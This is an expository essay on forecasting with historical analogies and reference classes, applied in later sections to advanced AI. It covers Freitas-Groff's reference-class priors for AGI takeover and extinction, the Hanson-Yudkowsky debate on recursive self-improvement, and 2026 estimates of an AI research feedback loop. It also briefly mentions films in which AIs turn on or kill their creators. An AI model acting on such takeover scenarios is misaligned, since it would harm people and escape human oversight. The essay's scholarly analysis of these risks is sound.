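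The historian Ernest May, who studied many such cases, concluded that analogies had almost always misled American policymakers. Khong gives one example of analogies that helped. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy decided against an air strike on the Soviet missiles, in part because he feared repeating the mistakes of 1914 and didn't want to carry out a Pearl Harbor in reverse. He chose a naval blockade instead, and it worked. The historical record supports the claim that analogies can mislead leaders badly. Like the published hemlock cases, though, it doesn't show how often this happens, since historians have more reason to study a disastrous decision than a sensible one.

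### Did the analogies come before the decisions?

Leaders may decide first and look for a precedent afterwards. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* describes political actors who invoke historical lessons to sell policies they support for other reasons. Some rewrite the history to fit. Americans who favoured military intervention produced an account of the Vietnam War as winnable, which supported a lesson about staying the course. Vladimir Putin has used Munich to justify his aggression against Ukraine. In the 1980s, supporters of the American-backed rebels in Nicaragua warned of another Munich, while opponents warned of another Vietnam. Some of them very likely chose a side before they chose the analogy.

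Khong replies that leaders also use analogies to process information and work out what to do. He interviewed senior officials, studied newly declassified documents, and counted the analogies officials used in private separately from those they used in public. He argues that three analogies can account for American choices in Vietnam: Munich, the Korean War, and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954.

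The private record matters because an official who only wanted to persuade the public would not need to mention Munich in a closed meeting. But officials also have to persuade one another, so the record doesn't settle whether the analogy shaped their own opinions. Lodge spoke after three colleagues had attacked Ball's case, and he may just have wanted a forceful way to sum up their view. If so, Munich had little to do with his own opinion, though it may still have influenced the president's.

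People can draw different lessons from the same case, depending on which part they remember. In Korea, American-led forces had saved the South, which was a reason to believe that they could save South Vietnam. But China had entered the war after those forces advanced far into the North, which was a reason to keep the war in Vietnam limited. An essay on AI from the Rockefeller Foundation even describes Korea as the analogy for people who wanted to stay out of Vietnam, because the Korean War had become a quagmire. The more lessons a case can support, the less the analogy alone explains a decision, and the easier it is to find a reading that suits a decision already made.

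Gilovich's students provide some independent support for Khong. They had no policy to promote, yet the likenesses affected their recommendations. So an analogy can influence a choice even when people aren't already committed to a policy. The experiment can't show how much this happened in the American decision of 1965, because that depends on the particular people involved.

### Checking the case that came to mind

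In their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed some simple checks for officials. One is to write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation. Another is to list the similarities and differences between the present case and the remembered one.

At the July 1965 meeting, the first check would have put the request for 100,000 troops under "known", China's likely response under "unclear", and the claim that staying out would risk a world war under "presumed", although that claim was the main point of Lodge's argument. A list of differences would have included Germany's strength in 1938 and France's earlier defeat in Vietnam.

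Somebody still has to ask which differences are critical, as the ventilator was for the hemlock patient. These checks also start from a case that someone has already thought of, so an official may compare Vietnam carefully with Munich without ever thinking of a more useful war to compare it with.

Experiments on negotiation suggest that comparing cases helps people find relevant ones that look different. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (2003), in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, gave teams two training cases that involved the same bargaining strategy. Some teams compared the cases and identified the principle, while others studied each case separately. Teams that compared the cases were more likely to use the strategy in a new face-to-face negotiation, while teams that studied them separately did no better than teams with no training. In an experiment published in 2000, the same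 researchers found that comparing two cases nearly tripled the use of the principle in a later negotiation.

Comparison probably helps because two cases with the same structure usually differ in their surface details. Once people notice what the cases have in common, they can describe the principle without mentioning the original companies or products, and recognise it elsewhere. Working in a group did not help in this way, since teams did about as well as people negotiating alone. A committee can therefore still be misled by a precedent, particularly if its members all remember the same one.

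People can also make the comparison after they have stored the memories. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, found in five experiments and some computer simulations that comparing two negotiations at the moment of recall helped people retrieve others with the same structure, including events from their own lives. A government official who had only Munich in mind could try something similar by comparing it with Korea, asking what they had in common, and then looking for other wars with that feature.

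In these studies, though, the researchers knew which principle the two cases shared and that it would be useful in the test. No one can be as confident when choosing cases to train people to think about advanced AI. Two badly chosen cases could lead people to a principle that doesn't apply, and they might trust it more because they had seen it in both.

### Stories about AI

Many familiar stories are about AI. The Rockefeller Foundation's essay begins with three films: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 turns on the people it serves; *Her*, in which a man falls in love with a computer voice that is in relationships with thousands of others; and *Ex Machina*, in which a humanoid robot kills its creator and escapes. Someone using a fluent chatbot may well think of HAL, since both are computers that talk. A program that quietly ranks job applicants resembles none of these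 characters, even if it does more harm. One would predict this from the experiment with Karla the hawk, although it did not involve AI.

The stories that come to mind also depend on where people live. According to the essay, people in Japan more often see AI-powered robots as friendly, like the Tamagotchi digital pets of the 1990s. Two people in different countries could therefore read the same news about a household robot with opposite expectations, before either has learned anything about how it works.

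A survey experiment directly tested how stories about AI affect opinion. The researchers wrote short stories about several risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one giving statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, each read one story and reported their concern about AI risks before and after.

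Concern rose after every story, but significantly more after those with an individual victim. Participants also rated these stories as more vivid, and the researchers used a statistical analysis to attribute the difference in concern to the difference in vividness. This explanation is less certain than the difference in concern itself, because the researchers controlled whether a story had an individual victim but only measured how vivid people found it. Another effect of having an individual victim, such as sympathy, could have increased both vividness and concern.

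The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. It was set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. This shows that a story about AI can be highly persuasive even if the event in it has never happened. It doesn't show that people find fiction more persuasive than news, because the stories also differed in subject, and a nerve agent is more frightening than a biased camera.

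The participants were members of the public recruited online, and the researchers did not claim that this group was representative of the people who make decisions about AI, or that more concern is better. A person who had never thought about chemical weapons might have been too relaxed before reading the story, and a person who already expected the worst might have been too worried. Both could report the same increase in concern, and that increase would not show whether either had learned anything about the size of the risk.

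## Do many comparison cases forecast better than one?

Experiments suggest that people usually forecast better with several comparison cases than with one, though the gain depends on how they choose and combine the cases. Most of these experiments concern projects and disputes with many precedents, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to advanced AI.

### Why people start from the details

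Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* that decision makers strongly tend to treat each problem as unique. They take the inside view, relying on their plan and a scenario of how it will unfold, which tends to make their forecasts too optimistic. In *How to take the ‘outside view’*, an interview by the consulting firm McKinsey, Lovallo estimates that about 90% of companies planning to enter a market don't plan for how their competitors will react.

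Kahneman had seen the problem in his own work. He was on a team designing a course in decision making for Israeli schools, and he asked each member how long it would take to finish a draft of the textbook. All the answers were between 18 and 30 months, including the one from the team's curriculum expert. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average. The book took eight years and nobody used it, according to *The outside view*, a chapter of an online textbook.

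A plan lists the steps of a project but not the many unlikely events that could delay it. If 20 independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 64%. Records of past projects include the effects of such mishaps, even if nobody can name them in advance.

Treating each problem as unique can also make people too cautious. Suppose a manager, considering a project on its own, turns down an even chance of gaining £2 million or losing £1 million because the loss would be embarrassing. A company that took on 20 such projects would have only about a 6% chance of losing money overall, provided the outcomes were independent.

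People may ignore the record of past cases even when they have it. *The outside view* describes an experiment in which participants chose a treatment for an invented disease after reading its success rate and a story about one patient. When the treatment worked 90% of the time, 90% of participants chose it after a happy story but only 39% after an unhappy one. When it worked 30% of the time, 78% chose it after a happy story and 7% after an unhappy one.

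### Using a reference class

The outside view is most useful for big construction projects, which are numerous and often go wrong in the same way. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg found that cost forecasts were typically off by 44% for railways, 33% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Railway planners also overestimated demand by 51%. Planners can use his database to adjust a new estimate by the errors in earlier ones, as they did for London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh tram.

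In 2003 Lovallo and Kahneman set out a procedure for using such records. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds the distribution of its outcomes, and guesses where the new project falls in it. The forecaster then estimates how reliable such guesses are. The less reliable they are, the further the forecaster moves the guess towards the class average.

Their example is a studio executive who expects a film to take $95 million, when similar films took $40 million on average. The correlation between such forecasts and the results is 0.6, so the executive should keep only 0.6 of the $55 million difference:

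40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40) = $73 million.

Lovallo and Kahneman get $62 million because they subtract 0.6 of the difference between the executive's forecast and the average, instead of keeping 0.6 of it. This must be a slip, because by the same arithmetic an executive whose forecasts were perfectly reliable would have to discard them and use the average.

### Investors and films

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested the advice on private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies hoping to sell them at a profit. A reference class of comparable deals produced better forecasts than a few deals the investor already knew well.

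A McKinsey article describes an experiment in which a group at a private-equity company first forecast an ongoing investment from the bottom up, noting the key steps and milestones from beginning to end. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* recounts what seems to be the same experiment. The investors expected returns about 50% higher on their own deals than on comparable outside deals, and they lowered their forecasts when they learned of the gap.

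A lower forecast is not necessarily more accurate. An ongoing investment has no final return to check the forecast against, and some deals are better than average. The investors' change of mind is still evidence of a bias, because they could not all have had good reason to expect to beat deals they themselves considered similar.

The second study by Lovallo and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting film revenues. Regression estimates from past films how much each feature adds to revenue. The other method, which they called similarity-based forecasting, combines a reference class with similarity weights like those of Gilboa and Schmeidler. It forecast better than the regression models.

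This result favours weighting films by similarity over treating every film in the class equally, but someone still has to judge the similarity. *Assessing Box Office Performance* (2014) reports that producers usually compare a new script with five to ten past films they consider similar, and that it is unclear how to measure similarity between scripts. Two producers who agree on the method could still disagree about whether a script about a shark is more like films about animals or films about small towns.

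### Strikes, takeovers and a dam

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether experts forecast better when they have to look for several analogies. They suspected that people normally stop looking once they find one that supports their forecast. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales, which had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

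The researchers wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguising them where necessary, and listed three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others described as many similar conflicts as they could. For each one, they listed the similarities and differences, rated its similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the options. The researchers then used the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as the forecast.

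One expert compared a hostile bid for a telecommunications company to a bank takeover, a merger of government agencies and a merger of two facilities, and rated these cases 8, 4 and 3. The bank takeover had the highest rating and corresponded to a sale at about the price offered, so that became the forecast.

| Conflict | Correct by chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
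| Hostile telecommunications takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupy a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Sports players threaten to strike | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee contests a downgraded job | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Manufacturer considers new technology | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Supermarket considers a new way to sell appliances | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Two countries dispute a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses demand higher pay | 33% | 73% | 57% |
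| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

Unaided experts were barely better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were more accurate than theirs in seven of the eight conflicts, though most were still wrong. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), also by Green and Armstrong, found that unaided experts were little better than novices.

Forecasts were also right more often when the expert had thought of two or more analogies (56%) than when the expert had thought of only one (38%). But the rule based each forecast on the highest-rated analogy and used the others only to break ties. When Green and Armstrong instead pooled all 210 analogies, using four different methods, accuracy was only 39% or 40%. Thinking of several cases may have helped experts find a good one, or the experts who could think of several may have known more about that sort of conflict.

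General experience doesn't explain the difference. Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less. Discussing the problem with colleagues did not improve accuracy either. In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies. They were right in 25% of these, while applying the rule to the same analogies would have given the correct forecast in 45%.

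Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, and 44 of the 106 unaided forecasts came from people who had tried to think of analogies and failed. These people did slightly better than the other unaided experts, so including them did not exaggerate the advantage of analogies. The evidence is still modest because the study covered only eight conflicts. Green and Armstrong calculated a 4% probability of such a large improvement arising by luck, using a one-sided test, which counts only improvement.

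They found just one relevant earlier experiment, in which 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first thought of similar situations were less optimistic and twice as likely to finish within their own estimate.

### Which cases are like advanced AI?

In Green and Armstrong's study, the best forecasts came from experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. These experts made 23 forecasts, and 60% were right. With advanced AI, people disagree about which analogy is closest, and the choice can determine the answer, as it did with the hemlock drinkers.

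Lovallo and Kahneman discuss the same difficulty in a more ordinary case. A chemical company plans to build a plant for olefins, the raw materials of many plastics, using a new processing technology. The obvious reference class is existing olefin plants, but other chemical plants with new technology may be a better guide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of 50 olefin plants opened late, as did 18 of 30 chemical plants with new technology. The chance of a delay is then 10% based on the olefin plants and 60% based on the plants with new technology. If only two earlier plants belonged to both classes and one opened late, the estimate based on those two is 50%, but with almost no evidence behind it.

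Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that it affects every major account of probability, not only the one that defines probability as frequency. He proposed treating conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a delay given that a plant makes olefins, as basic. This explains why the 10% and the 60% can both be correct. The company still has to decide which one to use when it gives customers delivery dates.

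People can also choose the reference class that gives the answer they want, which Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis". One participant in an online debate grouped the belief that self-improving AI would transform the world with other beliefs that a new world was coming, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson used earlier jumps in the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Each class implies a different forecast, and none has enough cases chosen independently of the argument to show that it is the right one.

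Yudkowsky developed the objection in *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue based on one of Plato's arguments for the immortality of the soul. Plato argues that waking follows sleep, so life must follow death. An invented opponent, Phaecrinon, asks why life is not like a candle, which does not relight itself after burning out. Plato replies that if people may argue about which class a case belongs to, every software manager will say that his project belongs with the ones that finished on time.

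Phaecrinon accepts the outside view for Christmas shopping and writing textbooks, because people have done these tasks many times, the same sorts of delay recur, and their predictions are usually too optimistic. He rejects it for processes with different internal causes, because then nobody can say which similarities matter. He points out that engineers can predict how a new kind of bridge will behave from what they know about its parts. People first landed on the Moon without a record of earlier landings to consult.

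Plato has a good reply to the engineering examples. We trust engineers' detailed calculations because such calculations have a record of success, so we are using the outside view to decide when to trust the inside view. Forecasts about unprecedented AI have no such record. Phaecrinon admits that reasoning about a poorly understood process is difficult and allows only very uncertain conclusions. But he thinks two people who disagree about causes can at least work out what they disagree about, and perhaps test it. Yudkowsky ends with Plato's reply that they might only come to agree on something foolish.

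Hanson put more trust in the outside view. He had written in 2007 that most, perhaps all, ways of overcoming bias involve letting an outside view overrule an inside view. He still wanted to know which outside views are valid and what would motivate people to use them. Motivation is a reasonable worry with AI forecasters, because somebody who has spent years on a detailed theory of AI has a strong motive to say that the usual record doesn't apply, just as the software manager does.

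Another commenter objected to the suggestion that studies of social transitions rest on surface analogies no better than Plato's. The objection is fair, since an economist who compares AI with the industrial revolution may have a causal reason for the comparison, such as the way machines replace labour. But an economist who gives that reason is making an inside-view argument for the choice of reference class.

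A third reader suggested using the outside view for only some questions about AI. It seems appropriate for predicting how much progress a small team will make towards powerful AI, because many small teams have tried. By that standard, the answer in 2008 was "very little". It seems less appropriate for judging how powerful AI could become.

The experiments can't settle this disagreement because films, private-equity deals and pay disputes have plenty of precedents with similar causes. Both Hanson and Yudkowsky would expect the outside view to do well on them. A useful test would compare the two methods on events unlike anything before them, with both sides choosing their reference classes and theories before knowing the results.

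### A prior for human extinction

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used several reference classes rather than one to estimate a prior for the risk that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause human extinction. A prior is a starting probability that people can adjust for the details, and AGI is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. The table gives his estimates of the risk over fifty years.

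| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| AI systems so far | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
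| The arrival of much more intelligent species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |

Going by the arithmetic means, someone who relies only on other alleged threats would put the risk at about 1 in 19,000, while someone who relies only on intelligent species would put it at about 1 in 15, more than 1,200 times higher. The choice of mean also makes a big difference. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, while the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to one high estimate, is about 1%. For all the classes together, Freitas-Groff gets about 4% with the arithmetic mean and 0.03% with the geometric mean. He concludes that different ways of interpreting and combining the classes give risks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

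Even within one class, the estimate depends on how one defines "intelligent species". About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) went extinct shortly after humans arrived. But Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape that caused extinctions, so he also divides that figure by the eight living species of great ape, which gives about 6%. Dividing the same figure by 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

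The figures for inventions have a similar problem. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical formula to avoid concluding that the risk is zero. Here, the formula divides 0.5 by the number of inventions plus one. Seven threatening inventions would give a risk of about 6%, and 80 would give about 0.6%. Counting nuclear weapons as one invention therefore gives a higher risk than counting each type of bomb separately. The lack of extinctions so far is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record one.

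Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and encourages people to change his weights. His geometric mean for AI systems so far is higher than the highest estimate, which is impossible for an average, so one of the figures must be wrong. He had described the method used for that class as a poor fit, and he gives the class little weight.

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to intelligent species, partly because people already use this comparison to argue that AI is dangerous. He reasons that if intelligence itself leads a species to take resources from others, the history of intelligent animals should show it. Animals often died out through disease, predation or over-harvesting, which might not be how AI would harm people. Freitas-Groff replies that all three are cases of a species expanding without regard to its neighbours, but he accepts that his estimate could be too high because people may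 be able to design AI, whereas animals did not design the humans who displaced them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also objects that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

The fifty-year estimate for species also depends on a model. Freitas-Groff assumes that superhuman AI would act faster than humans did, so he uses estimates of computing power to convert fifty years of AI activity into a longer period of human history. Someone who rejected that conversion would get a different estimate from the same record of extinctions.

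He also estimated what share of people's current resources AGI might control, using classes that included governments, companies and transformative inventions. His estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. These figures are much higher than those for extinction, but they measure something broader. AI could control a large share of resources without killing anyone, and might increase what humanity can achieve.

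Freitas-Groff expects critics to call this reference class tennis. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of estimates shows what range is reasonable, and that the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to get a high or low figure. The last point is the most convincing. Two people who put the risk at 1 in 19,000 and 1 in 15 can see from his table that they disagree about whether AI is more like an asteroid or more like the first humans to reach a continent with mammoths.

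## What did Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about?

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, and about how to predict this. Hanson based his forecast on earlier jumps in economic growth, while Yudkowsky based his on a theory of how a mind could improve itself. They argued in 2008 on a blog they shared, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" refers to an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

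Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. Hanson expected it to come first from emulations, which are software copies of real human brains, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write it directly. They disagreed most about the chance that one hand-written AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

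### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep its improvements to itself and go on making better tools until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's research team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Their tools had apparently not made them radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped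 Engelbart much, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky called the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He cared about how directly a project's output feeds into its own next round of work. A better mouse helps an engineer without changing the engineer's brain.

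### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson's other argument came from the long history of growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over 2 million years of hunting and gathering, doubling about every 250,000 years. Farmers then doubled their numbers about every 900 years. According to Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, his analysis has growth speeding up by another factor of 60 with the Industrial Revolution, to a doubling about every 15 years. The last column of the table is the length of each era divided by its doubling time.

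| Era | Began (years ago) | Doubling time | Speed-up on the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million | 250,000 years | – | 8 |
| Farming | 10,000 | 900 years | about 250 times | 11 |
| Industry | 200 | 15 years | about 60 times | 13 |

If eras last about ten doublings, the next jump in the growth rate is due. Hanson thought it was perhaps already overdue and would be substantially overdue in a century. A further speed-up of 60 times would make the economy double every three months, and one of 250 times, every three weeks. Hanson forecast slightly faster growth, with the economy doubling every week to month after a transition of a few years at most.

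Hanson accepted that growth could be very fast, with an economy that doubles every month and so grows about 4,000-fold in a year, but he doubted that one project would get most of that growth. Early life seems to have eliminated every rival form of life, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed this mainly to information leaking between competitors, partly because they shared more standards, and he expected leaks to limit any AI project's lead too.

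Yudkowsky rejected predicting the next jump from the earlier ones, because doing so assumes that the same causes are still at work. His example was Moore's Law, the long, steady exponential improvement of computer chips, which human engineers produced while thinking at human speed. If minds a million times faster took over their work, he argued, progress should speed up, and extending the old curve past that point would ignore what had been causing it. He also complained that Hanson's method gave the same doubling time whether the next big invention was a self-improving superintelligence or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points.

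Hanson answered that his forecast was an average over whatever might come next, and that he had never claimed the type of invention made no difference. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series stopped, Hanson put the probability between a quarter and a half. This large concession leaves the growth eras as a reasonable starting estimate, but one that can't rule out much.

The division of history into eras is also open to question. *Hyperbolic growth* treats the same history as one long acceleration, and describes a possible future in which the economy doubles in 20 years, then 10, then 5, then 2. In the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one participant pointed out that the data are noisy and that hardly anyone had systematically measured how well a proposed pattern fits them. Hanson hadn't either. With only two or three jumps in the record,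 many curves will fit.

### Hammers and singularities

By June 2008, Yudkowsky was contrasting surface analogies like Hanson's with reasoning from deep causes. He criticized, for example, people who built neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, and expected them to think because they were parallel and interconnected like a brain. He said that two things that share one property need not share another. His example looks weaker now that the most capable AI systems are neural networks, but their likeness to a brain was still not enough to show in advance that they would work.

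Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008) that no feature is deep or superficial in itself, and that an abstraction should be judged by whether it suits the purpose. To calculate how hard a hammer hits, you need its length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in the recoil. To decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, you need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. Comparing its texture and colour to a mask's won't tell you how hard it is to carry, but will help if you are choosing something to hang on the wall. He claimed that studies of innovation and economic growth provide suitable abstractions for the creation of machine minds, and that humans, farming and industry are relevantly alike in those terms.

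Yudkowsky asked how Hanson knew which features suited which purpose. Hanson had written that how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. But a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and is very annoying to carry. Anyone who hears this adds shape to the list at once, because they imagine trying to fit the pin into the kit. Yudkowsky concluded that the features had been chosen using a causal picture all along. Grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI as "singularities" therefore nearly settles the argument in advance, because it assumes that they work alike.

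Yudkowsky was right that the grouping needs a causal defence, but Hanson had one. He described foom as a sudden speed-up in a system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge, caused by a stronger feedback from growth to further growth. Economists study such systems, and thousands of researchers had spent decades testing economic abstractions on other cases. Yudkowsky's favoured abstraction, the "optimization process", had no such record, and one reader pointed out that it was just as broad as "singularity". But the economists' cases had all involved human researchers. The success of their abstractions in those cases is good evidence about AI only if replacing human researchers with AI leaves the important relations unchanged.

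### Folding the graph in on itself

Yudkowsky defines an optimization process as anything that reliably hits a small target in a large space of possibilities. If you put the parts of a car together at random, you almost never get something that can travel, but engineers routinely build cars that can. Natural selection also hits small targets when it produces cats and butterflies.

He then distinguished the process from its products. Natural selection makes better cats without changing how natural selection works. Scientists build on earlier science, but with much the same brains as the first farmers. Occasionally a product does alter the process and speed it up, as when sexual reproduction evolved and selection could start recombining genes. An AI able to redesign itself would do this all the time, because it would be improving the system that makes the improvements.

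Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed, a graph of its position is a straight line. If its speed is proportional to how far it has already gone, the graph is an exponential curve. He called this folding the graph in on itself. For an AI that used its ideas to improve itself, he expected the curve to be flat if the AI was below a certain threshold and explosive if it was above.

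A slightly more general equation shows where such a threshold could lie. If x is the level reached so far, let

speed of improvement = k × x^p

where k is a constant and p measures how strongly past progress helps further progress. The wheelbarrow has p = 1, and each doubling takes the same time. If p is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and progress slows down. If p is 1.5, each takes about 0.7 times as long. If the first doubling then took a year, the equation would fit infinitely many of them into about three and a half years, though in reality something would run out first. A feedback loop is compatible with all three outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point, that such a loop "supplies no growth law by itself".

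Yudkowsky gave no value for anything like p, and wrote that it had never occurred to him that his view should yield numbers. He considered the objection that each further improvement might require exponentially more work. He answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and each step toward human intelligence had not taken exponentially longer than the last. His own argument here relies on an analogy between the evolution of brains and a program rewriting its code, and he admitted that this was "still mere analogic reasoning". Hanson did not accept the inference. He wrote that an AI might be fully able to change itself and still lack the wisdom to make useful changes.

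Hanson also tried to test the theory on the past. If changes to the optimizing process matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first many-celled animals, and at most two fitted the theory. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farming. He guessed that the rise of industry depended more on networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy, than on a scientific way of thinking.

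Yudkowsky replied that growth was the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better. It may replace the old wolves, but if the supply of rabbits is fixed, there will be fewer wolves, even though evolution has found a better design. He was more interested in how quickly such designs replace one another, which the fossil record hardly shows.

The wolf example is a fair objection to Hanson's test. But Hanson had asked in an earlier exchange why a future change to the optimizing process should cause a speed-up if past changes had no visible connection with speed-ups. Yudkowsky could keep the historical record from counting against his theory only by giving up most of the support the record might have provided.

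### What would a deep theory predict?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a similar problem in a long written discussion with Yudkowsky in 2021. By then Yudkowsky was saying that his view of how powerful minds pursue goals was an application of a deep fundamental theory. Ngo asked what successful advance predictions had come from that theory.

Some readers thought this was the wrong test. Thermodynamics implies a maximum efficiency for heat engines, the Carnot limit. One reader said that if an inventor showed him an engine that seemed to exceed this limit, he would look for a hidden source of energy before he doubted the theory. Another argued that such laws follow from more basic facts about physics, so a critic has to dispute those facts or show that the theory doesn't apply to the case.

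Ngo replied that loose theories can fit almost any outcome. Somebody who saw AI as the next stage of capitalism could treat even human extinction as further evidence that capitalism was becoming more destructive. He was happy for Yudkowsky to trust his own intuitions, but asked what other people should believe if they had no time to learn those intuitions.

I find no reply in the example of thermodynamics to that question.

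Engineers trust the Carnot limit partly because any engine built since the 1820s could have disproved it, and none has. Yudkowsky's theory had no comparable record of tests, so outsiders had less reason to rely on it, even if it was sound.

The researcher Aryeh Englander noticed that in such disputes, people who rely on historical precedent and extrapolated data tend to be sceptical about AI risk, while people who rely on theoretical models tend to be worried. He put Hanson near the first extreme and Yudkowsky near the second, but granted that each method needs some of the other. The pattern may be real, but relying on precedent doesn't guarantee a reassuring conclusion, since Hanson used it to forecast an economy that doubles every month. People may also pick the method that suits what they already believe.

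### The feedback loop in 2026

Hanson still doubted foom in 2019, but he expected AI to arrive later than he had in 2008. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that people still overestimated the foom scenario and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He argued that most innovation consists of many small steps, but said that examples of big, sudden innovations could change his view. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, which makes a wait of a century look much less likely but doesn't show that progress comes in big steps.

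Economists have since put numbers on the loop that Yudkowsky described. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

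They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent improving them have both roughly tripled each year. The third quantity is about 6.5, based on how index scores relate to computing power. For the loop to sustain itself, the middle quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. At that level, one more point on the index would raise research effort by 15%, and the resulting improvement in algorithms would eventually add about one more point.

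They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. At that rate, an extra point leads to only about 0.6 of another point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than elevenfold over those 16 points.

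Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But they also think the effect of each point is increasing, which an average over 16 points can hide. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17%, above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. They cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With that figure and no other change, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

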